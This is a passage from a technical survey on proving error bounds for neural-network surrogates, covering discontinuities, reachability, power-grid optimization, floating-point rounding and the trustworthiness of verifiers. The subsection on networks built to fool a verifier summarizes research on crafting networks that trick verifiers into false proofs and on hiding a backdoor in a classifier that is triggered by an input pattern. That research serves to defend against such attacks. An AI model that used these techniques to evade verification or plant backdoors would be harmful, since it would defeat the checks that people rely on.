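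The proof then covers only the inputs for which the test chooses the right network. If the assumed boundary is off by 0.001, the inputs between it and the true boundary go to the wrong network, and their errors may be J + ε or more. A fixed boundary also does not help when the jump moves, as a shock does, unless its path is known.

Another option is to subtract the jump. With one input, f(x) minus a step of height J at p is continuous, so an ordinary network can approximate it. The surrogate then adds the step back, so its worst-case error equals the network's. *Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (2026) similarly uses a deep network for the jump and a shallow one for the smooth remainder. Both networks are built from continuous waves, however, so the worst-case error of their sum is still at least J/2.

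Networks with step units can represent jumps directly. Dittrich, Potocki and Grohs (2026), in *The Information-Theoretic Benefit of Shared Representations under Orthogonality Constraints*, use them to approximate functions with many jumps, measuring error in the worst-case norm. They prefer this norm because a surrogate for a physical system may be evaluated at any point in space or time, including boundary points that barely affect an average error.

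Hu and colleagues show that two hidden layers are enough to represent any piecewise polynomial exactly on a known mesh of triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. Units in the first layer compute max(0, z) plus a step, so the second layer can determine which element contains the input. For a square cut into two triangles, with a different linear function on each, the first layer needs at most 20 units and the second at most 6. The weights come directly from the mesh and the polynomials, without training.

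This smaller network outputs zero on the edges of the triangles. Because the edges have no area, these zeros don't affect an average error, but they do count in a worst-case error. Hu and colleagues also describe a version that sets the values on edges and corners separately, which raises the second layer to 33 units in this example.

Step units are harder to train than ReLU units. The slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the gradient gives no information about whether to move the jump. In Hu and colleagues' first layer, the ReLU part passes on a gradient, but they point out that this gradient doesn't account for jumps. So choosing the mesh still requires knowledge of f.

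### Bounding an average error instead

The average error can be small even when the reference f has a jump. Suppose f jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of a domain of length 1, and N replaces the jump with a straight ramp of slope L. The root mean square error is √(1/(12L)), which is 0.029 for L = 100 and 0.0029 for L = 10,000. The worst-case error is 1/2 for both slopes.

No slope is best, because a steeper ramp always gives a smaller average error. Training can therefore keep increasing the weights without reaching an optimum. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) shows that deep networks can have this problem even when the target function is continuous.

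Petersen and Voigtlaender work out how large a network has to be. They consider functions with d inputs that are smooth except for jumps along smooth surfaces, where β measures the smoothness of both the function and the surfaces. A ReLU network with about

ε^(−2(d−1)/β)

nonzero weights can bring the L² error down to ε, and the number of layers doesn't depend on ε. They also prove that this growth can't be improved if each weight is stored with a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε).

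The exponent comes from how accurately the network has to reproduce the surface where the jump occurs. If the jump has size 1, a network with an L² error of ε can be on the wrong side of it in a region of volume ε², so it has to reproduce the surface to within about ε². Describing a surface of dimension d − 1 and smoothness β that accurately takes about (ε²)^(−(d−1)/β) pieces. With three inputs and β = 2, an error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many weights. With 31 inputs it would take 10³⁰ times as many, unless the jump depends on only a few smooth combinations of the inputs, in which case the number of combinations replaces d in the formula.

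This is another existence theorem, so a trained network still needs its own proof. One way is to start from a bound that leaves out a band. On a domain of volume 1, if the error is at most ε outside a band of volume v and at most B inside it, the root mean square error is at most √(ε² + B²v). With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and v = 0.009, this bound is 0.095, and nearly all of it comes from the band.

An average bound limits how many inputs can have large errors but doesn't identify them. If the root mean square error is at most 0.01, the error can exceed 0.1 on at most 1% of the domain. That may be enough for estimating the average heat loss of many buildings, but it is a poor guarantee for an optimizer, which might choose a design from that 1%.

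### Accepting a range of outputs

The last remedy changes what counts as a correct answer near the jump. Let f_low(x) be the smallest value that f takes within a distance δ of x, and f_high(x) the largest. Instead of a single correct value, the reference is now the whole range between them, and the claim to prove is

f_low(x) − ε ≤ N(x) ≤ f_high(x) + ε

for every x in the domain. Far from the jump, the range is narrow and this is almost an ordinary error bound, loosened by at most L_f δ. Within δ of the jump, the network may output anything between the values on the two sides.

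For the jump from 0 to 1, a network with slope 100 can satisfy this claim with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0045. Its output rises from 0.05 to 0.95 across the band and is constant elsewhere. A verifier can check the claim on three intervals, because f_low and f_high are constant on each.

This is often a reasonable way to describe a switching controller. If a thermostat's sensor is accurate only to within δ, even f doesn't determine whether the heater will be on near the switching temperature. An output of 0.5 can also represent a heater that switches rapidly and is on half the time.

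For a material that either breaks or holds, an output of 0.5 has no such meaning. Rounding the output to 0 or 1 gives a definite prediction, and the claim then guarantees that this prediction is correct for some stress within δ of the one entered. An engineer can use this guarantee by keeping every planned stress more than δ below the lowest stress at which the surrogate predicts a break.

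## What does a proved bound say about the system that uses the surrogate?

An error bound limits how far N(x) can be from f(x) at a single input. Users usually need to know something about a larger system, such as whether a tank can overflow or whether a design is close to the cheapest one. Using the bound to answer such a question requires a further argument, which depends on how the system uses N.

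### Trajectories

Suppose that f gives the rate at which a system's state changes, so that ẋ = f(x), and that ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε has been proved on X. Abate and colleagues replace the original system with

ẋ = N(x) + d, ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where the disturbance d may vary in any way over time within its limit. Their transfer theorem states that every trajectory of the original system in X is also a trajectory of this disturbed surrogate.

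To prove this, take a trajectory x(t) of the original system and define d(t) = ẋ(t) − N(x(t)). Since ẋ = f(x), this equals f(x(t)) − N(x(t)), whose norm is at most ε as long as x(t) is in X. So x(t) solves the disturbed equation for this d. The argument needs no Lipschitz constant, and Mathiesen and colleagues use the same one for systems that move in discrete steps.

So if no trajectory of the disturbed surrogate leads from a given starting region to a bad region, no trajectory of the original system does either. The theorem covers the original system only while it stays in X, but the same analysis can also show that it stays there. If the disturbed surrogate never reaches the edge of X, the original system can't either, because its trajectory up to the edge would also be a trajectory of the disturbed surrogate.

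The water tank from earlier has f(x) = 1.5 − √x and a proved tolerance of 0.007. The level starts at 1, and we want to know whether it can exceed 2.3. N can be up to 0.007 above f, and d can add another 0.007, so the level in the disturbed surrogate rises at a rate of at most 1.514 − √x. This is negative once √x exceeds 1.514, so the level never passes 1.514², or about 2.292. Therefore, the level under the real f never exceeds 2.3.

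A failed safety proof leaves open whether the original model is safe. For example, the level in the original model approaches 2.25 and never exceeds 2.26. But even if N were exactly equal to f, a constant disturbance of 0.007 would push the level toward 1.507², or about 2.271. An analysis of the disturbed surrogate has to include this trajectory, so it can't prove the limit of 2.26, although the original model can't follow that trajectory. The user can try again with a smaller ε, or simulate f from the same starting state to see whether it also exceeds the limit.

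To prove that the original system is unsafe, we need a starting state from which the surrogate reaches the bad region under every possible disturbance. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a region from states that must reach it. It uses the "must" states to prove that a system reaches its goal, but the same calculation could prove that a system reaches a bad region.

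### The comparison with Flow\*

To analyze the disturbed surrogate, Abate and colleagues turn the ReLU network into a set of modes, one for each on/off pattern of its neurons that occurs in X. In each mode, the equation of motion is linear apart from the disturbance. SpaceEx, a tool for such systems, computes a region that contains every state the system can reach within a given time. Flow\* computes such a region for the original nonlinear equations. The table compares the total time each approach takes to prove safety over one to two units of time, including training and certifying the network for the surrogate.

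| Model | Modes | Surrogate with SpaceEx | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential system | 12 | 308 s | failed after 1,034 s |
| Water tank | 6 | 49 s | failed |
| Square-root model | 12 | 19 s | failed |
| Cube-root model | 32 | 59 s | failed |

Flow\* was faster on both models it could handle, by a factor of 165 on the jet engine. The surrogate is more useful for the other four. Three have the infinite slopes discussed earlier, and on the fourth, the exponential system, Flow\*'s error estimates grew out of control before the end of the period. Most of the surrogate's time went into training and certification, which don't depend on the starting region or the bad region, so further safety questions about the same model would take much less time to answer.

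Over longer periods the disturbance can drive trajectories far apart, much as a small residual can produce a large error. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid this with the 50-step network mentioned earlier, which outputs all the future states at once, so the tolerance of 0.1 applies directly to each state. They also suggest using a different ε on each box, which makes the disturbance smaller where the network is more accurate. If the proof fails on some boxes, one can exclude them, which in a safety proof means adding them to the bad region.

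### Reachable sets with a certified error

A network can also represent the set of dangerous states directly. Let g(x) be negative or zero inside the bad region and positive outside it. For a system that starts in state x at time t, let V(t, x) be the lowest value g reaches before a final time T, when the controller maximizes this value and an adversarial disturbance minimizes it. The dangerous states are those with V ≤ 0. V solves a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, so a network can learn it in the same way as a PINN.

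Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use dReal to bound the errors of such a network. If the network is within ε₁ of g at the final time and its residual never exceeds ε₂, they show that

|V(t, x) − N(t, x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

The bound grows only in proportion to the remaining time, as it did for the heat equation, because the equation contains the derivatives of V but not V itself. If ε is the right-hand side, a state is dangerous when N ≤ −ε, not dangerous when N > ε, and undecided in between.

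They tested this on the states that a mass with controlled acceleration can reach within one unit of time, using a network with one hidden layer of 16 units. After 14 minutes of training, dReal certified ε = 0.30 in 23 minutes. At 0.27 it found a counterexample within 22 seconds, but after three minutes of retraining it proved the bound in 46 minutes. A proof for 0.243 took 92 minutes. At 0.2187 dReal found another counterexample, and retraining couldn't get even the sampled errors below that value. The starting set was x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5, and raising this limit by 0.243 would enlarge its area by almost half, so the smallest proved tolerance is rather coarse.

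*ConDR* (2026) points out that a residual of one sign pushes the network's output above V, so some dangerous states look safe, while a residual of the other sign only makes the predicted dangerous set larger than necessary. A user who cares only about safety therefore needs a strict limit only on residuals of the first sign.

### Optimization

Let x̂ minimize the surrogate N and let x\* minimize the true cost f, both over the same part of X. If the error is at most ε, then

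f(x̂) ≤ N(x̂) + ε ≤ N(x\*) + ε ≤ f(x\*) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because x̂ minimizes N. The true objective value of the chosen design is therefore at most 2ε above that of the best design. If the optimizer stops within η of the minimum of N, the limit becomes 2ε + η.

The design itself may be far from the best one. Suppose that f(x) = 0.02x for x between 0 and 1, and that N(x) = 0.01 everywhere. The error never exceeds ε = 0.01. Every x minimizes N, so the optimizer may return x = 1, while the true minimum is at x = 0, as far away as the interval allows. The value f(1) exceeds the minimum by 0.02, which is exactly 2ε.

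If f is strongly convex, the location can't be so far off. Strong convexity with constant μ means that f curves upward at least as much as a parabola with second derivative μ. It follows that

f(x) − f(x\*) ≥ (μ/2) ‖x − x\*‖²

Combining this with the 2ε bound gives ‖x̂ − x\*‖ ≤ 2√(ε/μ). With μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the chosen design is within 0.2 of the best one. Halving this bound requires dividing ε by four. N doesn't have to be convex.

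Limits on curvature can also tighten the earlier one-sided bound on the cost. In one example from Bounja and colleagues, the largest relevant underestimate is 0.25 and the bound is 0.75. If the curvature of both functions lies between 1 and 4, the exact worst case is about 0.43. But when the underestimate rises to 0.35, the worst case is 0.85 with or without the limits on curvature.

This improvement does not apply to a ReLU surrogate. It requires both functions to be strongly convex with slopes that change at a limited rate, but a ReLU network has no curvature within its linear pieces, and its slope jumps where they meet. The bound on the location still applies because it requires only f to be strongly convex.

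A surrogate may also stand in for a constrained quantity, such as a temperature that must stay below a limit. If the error is at most ε, a design that meets the limit according to N may actually exceed it by up to ε. Lowering the limit used with N by ε prevents this but also excludes some acceptable designs.

### Power grids

Grid operators have to find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand while keeping voltages, line currents and generators within their limits. This problem is called optimal power flow. A network can learn to predict the solution from the demand at each node, but a prediction close to the optimum may still break a limit. The quantity to bound is therefore the largest violation over all demands in the domain:

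max over x in X of max(0, c(x) − upper limit, lower limit − c(x))

where c(x) is, for example, the power of one generator according to the network. Bounding this doesn't require the optimal solution, only the network and the grid equations. In the power-flow benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the last part of each network computes the violations, so the verifier handles the physics as additional layers.

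*Learning Optimal Power Flow* introduced worst-case guarantees for such networks in 2020, on grids with up to 300 nodes. The proved worst-case violations were up to ten times as large as those found by conventional methods.

Giraud and colleagues compare two designs on grids with 57 to 793 nodes. In the first, a network predicts the generators' power and voltage, and a conventional solver computes the rest of the grid's state. Bounds can't be propagated through this iterative solver, so the proof covers only the generators. In the second, a network predicts the voltage at every node. All other quantities then follow from formulas, so every limit can be verified. The second design runs at 6,780 to 60,397 times the speed of solving the full problem, compared with 40 to 140 times for the first.

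The training method penalizes CROWN's bounds on the violations. The penalty applies to voltages and currents after 50 passes through the data, and also to generator power after 300. Voltages and currents come first because tighter limits on them tighten the bounds on their products. After training, a binary search gives the final proved limits.

The table shows violations of the generators' power limits in per-unit (pu), where 1 pu is normally 100 MW in such test grids. Demand at each node ranges from 60% to 100% of its nominal value. The test column is for networks trained with CROWN.

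| Nodes | Network predicts | Largest in 5,000 tests | Proved, ordinary training | Proved, CROWN training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Generator settings | 0 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | Generator settings | 0 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 | Generator settings | 0 | 29.7 | 16.5 |
| 793 | Generator settings | 0 | 38.9 | 4.11 |
| 57 | Voltages | 0.30 | 68.9 | 0.73 |
| 118 | Voltages | 1.48 | 71.0 | 2.32 |
| 300 | Voltages | 3.70 | 172 | 17.2 |
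| 793 | Voltages | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

For the networks that predict generator settings, the paper reports a reduction of at least 55%, but these figures imply only about 45% for the grids with 57 and 300 nodes.

The method made the networks easier to bound, but it's less clear that it made them safer. Giraud and colleagues attribute the huge bounds after ordinary training mainly to loose relaxations and to the search time limits of 100 or 300 seconds. In the tests, the largest violation by the voltage networks rose from 0.10 to 0.30 pu on the 57-node grid and from 1.21 to 1.48 pu on the 118-node grid. On the 793-node grid, the share of active power demand correctly matched at individual nodes fell from 89.5% to 84.9%, and training the network took 42% longer.

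An operator can cut a generator's setting back to its limit but can't do this with a voltage or a line current, so whether the remaining violations matter depends on the quantity. The method eliminated all line violations on the 57-node grid and reduced the proved bound on the other grids to between 0.61 and 2.12. The worst-case voltage violation on the 793-node grid fell from 53 to 0.35 pu, which is still too large for practical use because grid voltages normally stay near 1 pu.

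Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, argue that screening networks by their worst case is too pessimistic. They cite networks whose solutions average less than 1% above the optimal cost but can be more than 100% above it in the worst case. They instead check each answer when it is used. One network produces a schedule, and a second produces a solution to the dual problem, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on the cost of any schedule. If the schedule costs 102 and the lower limit is 100, the schedule is at most 2% above the optimum. If the gap is larger than the user allows, a conventional solver takes over.

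On a model of the European grid with 9,241 nodes, this method was up to 925 times as fast as the conventional solver with a guaranteed gap of 1%, and over 1,000 times as fast with 2%. Such a speed-up is possible only if the solver is rarely needed. If one query in 100 went to the solver and took the usual time, the whole batch could be at most 100 times as fast. The method also needs both networks to produce solutions that satisfy all their constraints. The gap can close completely only if the problem is convex, and the full equations for alternating current make it non-convex.

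### Inputs outside the domain

A bound on X doesn't limit the error anywhere else. If the domain covers demands from 60% to 100% of nominal, a night-time demand of 55% is outside it. If X is a box, a program can easily check whether an input lies in it, but the system still needs another way to handle inputs that don't. If f and N have known Lipschitz constants that also hold outside X, the error at a distance s from X is at most ε + (L_f + L_N)s, which may be tight enough for small excursions.

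*Learning Optimal Power Flow* found the worst predictions at the edge of the training domain, and lowered the proved violations by training on a larger domain than the one to be certified. Giraud and colleagues instead kept the trained networks and certified smaller domains. For the networks that predict generator settings, this reduced nearly all violations to almost zero. For the voltage networks, large proved violations remained even on very small domains, because the bounds on the grid equations stayed loose. Shrinking the domain also leaves more real inputs outside it.

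### Gradients and derived quantities

A bound on the error in N doesn't limit the error in its slope. Suppose f(x) = x on [0, 1] and N zigzags around it within 0.01, with slopes that alternate between 11 and −9. N then has a valley every 0.004. An optimizer that follows the slope downhill from x = 0.9 stops in the nearest valley, where the true cost is still about 0.9, although the minimum is 0. The 2ε guarantee doesn't apply because the optimizer hasn't found the lowest value of N.

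The average slope over a longer distance is more reliable, because the average slopes of N and f between two points a distance h apart differ by at most 2ε/h. With ε = 0.01 and h = 0.5, the difference is at most 0.04. An optimizer that uses the slope at a single point requires a separate bound on the derivative.

Calculations that use the network's output can also magnify its error. In a power grid, the current in a line is a constant times the voltage difference between its ends. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line where this constant is 5,000, so a voltage error of 0.01 pu becomes a current error of about 50 pu. The tolerance has to be small enough for the quantity the user needs, which may not be the one the network predicts.

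### Model error

When f is only a model of the physical system, its error adds to the surrogate's. If the real rate of change differs from f(x) by at most δ, it differs from N(x) by at most δ + ε, so the transfer theorem still holds if the disturbance bound is raised to δ + ε. Abate and colleagues instead define ε as the bound on the total error, so the network must be within ε − δ of f.

In the tank example, suppose the real rate can differ from the formula by up to 0.05. The disturbance can then be up to 0.057, and the proved limit on the level rises from 2.292 to 1.564², or about 2.446, which is too high to prove that the level stays below 2.3. Even a perfect surrogate would give a limit of about 2.403, so a more accurate network would help only a little.

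The errors also add in optimization. If the model's cost is within δ of the real cost and the surrogate is within ε of the model, the design that minimizes the surrogate has a real cost at most 2(δ + ε) above the real optimum.

No proof about the network can supply δ. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that learns a system's dynamics from samples, then tries to prove a region safe for the learned model. Applying such a proof to the real system requires a limit on the difference between the model and the system. That limit has to rest on an assumption about the physical system, as it would for any function known only through samples.

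## Does the proof hold for the program that runs?

The proofs so far treat N as a function on real numbers. The program rounds the result of almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. Neural networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 50,000, neighboring numbers in this format are 1/256 (about 0.0039) apart. Near 100,000, the gap is twice as large.

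The surrogate with the spike from the valve example shows the effect. At x = 1, well past the spike, its four hidden units contribute 5, 49,980, −99,940 and 49,960 to the output. The last three cancel, and adding the constant 20 gives N(1) = 25, which is exactly f(1). In single precision, rounding turns 49,980 into 49,980.0039. If the program adds the terms from left to right, the result is 25.0039. If it adds the two large positive terms first, their sum is halfway between two single-precision numbers and rounds to 99,940, which cancels the −99,940 and leaves exactly 25.

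ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, does not fix the order of operations. The same file can therefore give different outputs on different machines (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*).

Suppose a verifier proves that this surrogate is within 0.001 of f for x between 0.6 and 1. The proof is correct, because N equals f there, but the program that adds from left to right is wrong by 0.0039 at x = 1. In general, if the proved error bound is ε and rounding moves the output by at most ρ, the program's error is at most ε + ρ. To guarantee a bound of ε for the program, the verifier has to prove a bound of ε − ρ.

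Rounding can also destroy a property that a proof relies on, such as monotonicity. Manino and colleagues give the example of the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. The earlier method for surrogates that never underestimate relies on a monotonic network, so it would need a small safety margin to allow for such dips.

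### Networks built to fool a verifier

Rounding inside the verifier can lead to a false proof. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses the mixed-integer encoding. They built small networks in which the signal that decides the output disappears if the solver adds numbers in an unfavorable order. Every network had inputs that violated the claim, but MIPVerify reported that none existed, whichever of three solvers it used. They also showed how to hide such a structure in an ordinary image classifier as a backdoor that lets anyone who knows the input pattern control the output. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

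A verifier based on bound propagation can avoid this problem by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Its own calculation is then safe, but the deployed network may still differ from the one it analyzed. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic and fail only in a particular deployment environment. Every sound verifier they knew of gives the wrong answer for these networks, because the property it proves for the exact network doesn't hold for the deployed program.

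Ordinary networks seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined three image classifiers with a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. The certifier certifies that every image within a given distance of a test image gets the same predicted class. A search found no false certificates at the standard distances, but it found some at distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice.

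Murray then added large constants to the networks. These constants cancel in exact arithmetic, much as the spike's terms do at x = 1. Test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. But the search now found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for the three networks, between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued, and it could have missed others.

### Adding a rounding term

The value of ρ can be calculated. When a program adds n terms, each the rounded product of a weight and an input, the total rounding error is at most about

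n × u × (the sum of the terms' absolute values)

where u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, in single precision. This limit holds for any order of addition. For the spiked surrogate at x = 1, the output layer adds five terms whose absolute values total about 200,000, so the limit is about 0.06. The straight-line surrogate 20 + 5x has two terms that total 25, and its limit is 0.000003. Rounding is therefore a concern mainly when large numbers cancel, or when the tolerance is extremely tight.

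Each layer of a deep network passes its rounding error to the next layer. The next layer can magnify that error by at most its Lipschitz constant, and then adds its own rounding error. ReLU adds no rounding error. A valid ρ must cover every input in the domain, and the proof must also rule out overflow, which occurs when a number is too large for the format.

Murray uses a limit of this kind to make certificates valid for the program. The certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds the rounding limit separately. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Most of the networks tested lost few certificates. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, lost more, but Murray recovered most of them by running the network in double precision and measuring the actual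 deviation. The theory doesn't yet cover smooth units such as tanh, whose values a computer can only approximate.

These certificates concern classifiers, but the rounding limit could equally serve as ρ in an error bound for a surrogate.

### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program's source code, including its rounding, rather than an idealized network. General-purpose tools for checking C programs can do this in principle. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks, with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per program.

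One group of programs is very close to the subject of error bounds. The reference function is the polynomial

g(x) = 0.125x⁴ − 0.25x³ − 0.75x² + x + 0.5

for x between −2 and 3. Manino and colleagues trained 16 ReLU networks on 100 samples of it and found the input at which each network's error was largest. The tools then had to decide whether the network stays within a given tolerance of a linear approximation of g on a short interval around that input. With six tolerances per network, three of them achievable and three not, this makes 96 claims.

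| Tool | Polynomial networks: correct (of 96) | All programs: correct (of 912) | All programs: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 45 | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 6 | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 0 | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 0 | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 0 | 9 | 0 |

None of the tools gave a wrong answer on the polynomial networks, but ESBMC solved only the six simplest cases and six tools solved none. All the researchers also work on ESBMC, though they ran it without changes. In the other tests, most of the wrong answers were false alarms. Many of CBMC's arose because it had no model of how functions such as the exponential behave and allowed them to return almost any value. When the researchers supplied C code for these functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25. PeSCo's ten errors are more worrying, because it declared unsafe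 programs safe.

Manino and colleagues ran each polynomial network on every single-precision number between −2 and 3 so that they would know the right answers in advance. There are about 2.15 billion such numbers, and the program can't receive any other input in that range, so the test is a proof. At a million evaluations per second, it would take 36 minutes for a network with one input and about 146,000 years for a network with two inputs over the same range.

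A proof about C code still depends on the compiler and the processor. The 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of even addition and multiplication to each implementation, so the proof has to assume that the compiler and processor follow the usual rounding rules.

### What dReal's tolerance means

dReal, which several of the earlier proofs used, has a numerical tolerance δ that is easy to confuse with an allowance for rounding in the deployed network. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) define it in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. The solver rewrites a formula as a set of equations of the form g(x) = 0, then gives one of two answers. "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution. "δ-sat" means only that a weakened formula has one, in which each equation g(x) = 0 becomes |g(x)| ≤ δ.

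For an error bound, the formula states that the error exceeds ε at some input. An answer of "unsat" therefore proves the bound at ε itself, with no allowance needed for δ. An answer of "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. Suppose ε = 0.007, δ = 0.001 and the true worst-case error is 0.0065. The solver may correctly return "unsat", because the bound holds, or "δ-sat", because the error exceeds ε − δ = 0.006 at some input. If the formula describes the network unit by unit, every unit's equation may be off by up to δ, and later weights can magnify these deviations, so the error at the reported input may be even lower than ε − δ.

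The tolerance makes the problem solvable. No algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines, but Gao and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always give one of the two weaker answers when the variables are bounded. Their proof resembles the covering bound. Since the functions are known, the algorithm can work out a grid fine enough that none of them changes by more than δ/4 between an input and a nearby grid point, then evaluate them on the grid.

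Even an "unsat" result applies to exact real arithmetic. It doesn't cover rounding in the program that runs N, so the user still has to add ρ.

### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and they contain ordinary bugs as well as rounding errors. Testing them is difficult because nobody knows the right answer to many benchmark problems. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this by using networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

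Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). Usually, the verifier instead writes out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. In the earlier example, a proof that ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) cannot reach 1.5 on [0, 2] would consist of two cases, with the second unit on and with it off, and the contradiction in each. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover the whole interval and that the arithmetic in each is right, regardless of how the verifier found them.

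Marabou can produce such proofs, but they become very large because a difficult claim may need a huge number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some of a verifier's optimizations also don't work while it is recording a proof. The paper proposes proving the claim for a simpler network and proving separately that the result carries over to the original. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the proof never uses. Its best version made proofs 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, but added 7 to 20% to the verifier's running time.

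The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. It could therefore make rounding errors of its own. Researchers have since built a checker that has been proved correct. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) reports that dReal can also produce proofs of its answers.

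A proof from Marabou would cover only part of the argument for the error bounds of Mathiesen and colleagues. A separate program computes the Taylor remainder on each box and would need its own proof, and a large test can involve millions of boxes.

### Checking the rules

A verifier can also be wrong because of a mistake in its mathematics. In bound propagation, each type of unit has a rule for enclosing its output, and researchers normally prove these rules by hand. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a program that automates these proofs.

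The upper line for an unstable ReLU unit is u(z − l)/(u − l). If someone leaves out a term and writes uz/(u − l) instead, an SMT solver can search for values of l, u and z at which the line falls below the unit's output. For example, at l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, the line gives 1/2 but the unit outputs 1. For the correct rule, the solver finds no such values.

Rules that substitute backward through several layers are harder to check because they must work in every possible network. ProveSound uses a single symbolic piece to represent all the relevant pieces of any network, and this piece is small enough for the solver to handle. The result applies to networks with any number of layers, but it covers only the rules. The code that implements them could still contain bugs.

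### A certifier with a proof of its own code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved their certifier's code correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They could do so because the certifier uses the product of the layers' spectral norms, the simplest of the Lipschitz bounds described earlier.

Tobler and colleagues found serious flaws in an earlier certifier that worked the same way. One bug produced Lipschitz constants that were far too small for networks with small weights. In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the certifier classed 98.42% as both correctly classified and safe from changes up to a certain size. Tobler and colleagues found changes within that size that made the network misclassify 8,682 of the certified images.

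Another flaw was that the earlier certifier used power iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from below, whereas a Lipschitz bound must never be too low. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result, which is never more than the spectral norm. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing the matrix W with WᵀW squares the spectral norm, so the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound on the original spectral norm, and usually a tighter one. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, repeating this step gives successive bounds of 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09.

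One certifier, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, computes with exact fractions. Its proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray later found false certificates from this certifier. Murray's own method accounts for rounding in the network, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the certifier that runs is an unverified Python program.

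Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. AI agents have begun to reduce that effort. For example, Murray, a sole author, developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements.

### One definition for running and proving

A network usually passes through several programs between training and deployment, and each conversion can change it. One program may pad the edges of an image differently from the next, or read the inputs in a different order. The verifier may then prove a result about a network that differs from the deployed one.

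George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with *TorchLean*, a system built in the proof assistant Lean 4. A user defines the network once, as a graph of basic operations. Lean can interpret the same graph with real numbers for a proof, single-precision numbers to run it, or intervals to bound its output. Another tool, such as a CROWN-based verifier, may find the bounds, but TorchLean accepts them only after checking the tool's certificate against this graph. The examples include PINNs, for which the bounds must also cover derivatives.

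TorchLean doesn't verify the external code used for fast GPU calculations. George and colleagues list this code as something the user has to trust. A proof about the graph therefore applies to a GPU run only if that code computes what the graph specifies.

### Proving the result instead of the network

Some applications need no guarantee about the network. In *NeuralCert*, Roeling (2026) uses networks to search for functions that improve known bounds in pure mathematics, including bounds on the gaps between prime numbers. The network only proposes a candidate. A second program rebuilds the candidate in an explicit form, such as a polynomial with rational coefficients, and produces a certificate. A third program, which shares no numerical code with the others, checks the certificate without using the network.

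This separation caught at least one false discovery. A network found a candidate with a score above 8, high enough for a new result about primes, and the score barely changed when Roeling refined the numerical grid. But the exact reconstruction failed because an inconsistency in the numerical integration had inflated the score. Roeling later certified a value just above 8 using a different kind of function.

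A surrogate can play the same role when it proposes a single design and the user can check that design with f. The schedules of Klamkin and colleagues work this way, since each one comes with a lower bound on the cost. At worst, rounding inside the network then leads to a poor candidate. The approach doesn't help a collision-avoidance system such as ACAS Xu, which has to act on the network's output before there is time to check it.

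## How do proved bounds compare with testing?

The usual alternative to a proof is a test, which compares N with f at a finite number of inputs. If f is the unknown solution of an equation, the test measures the residual at those inputs instead. Two networks from earlier sections show how a test can mislead.

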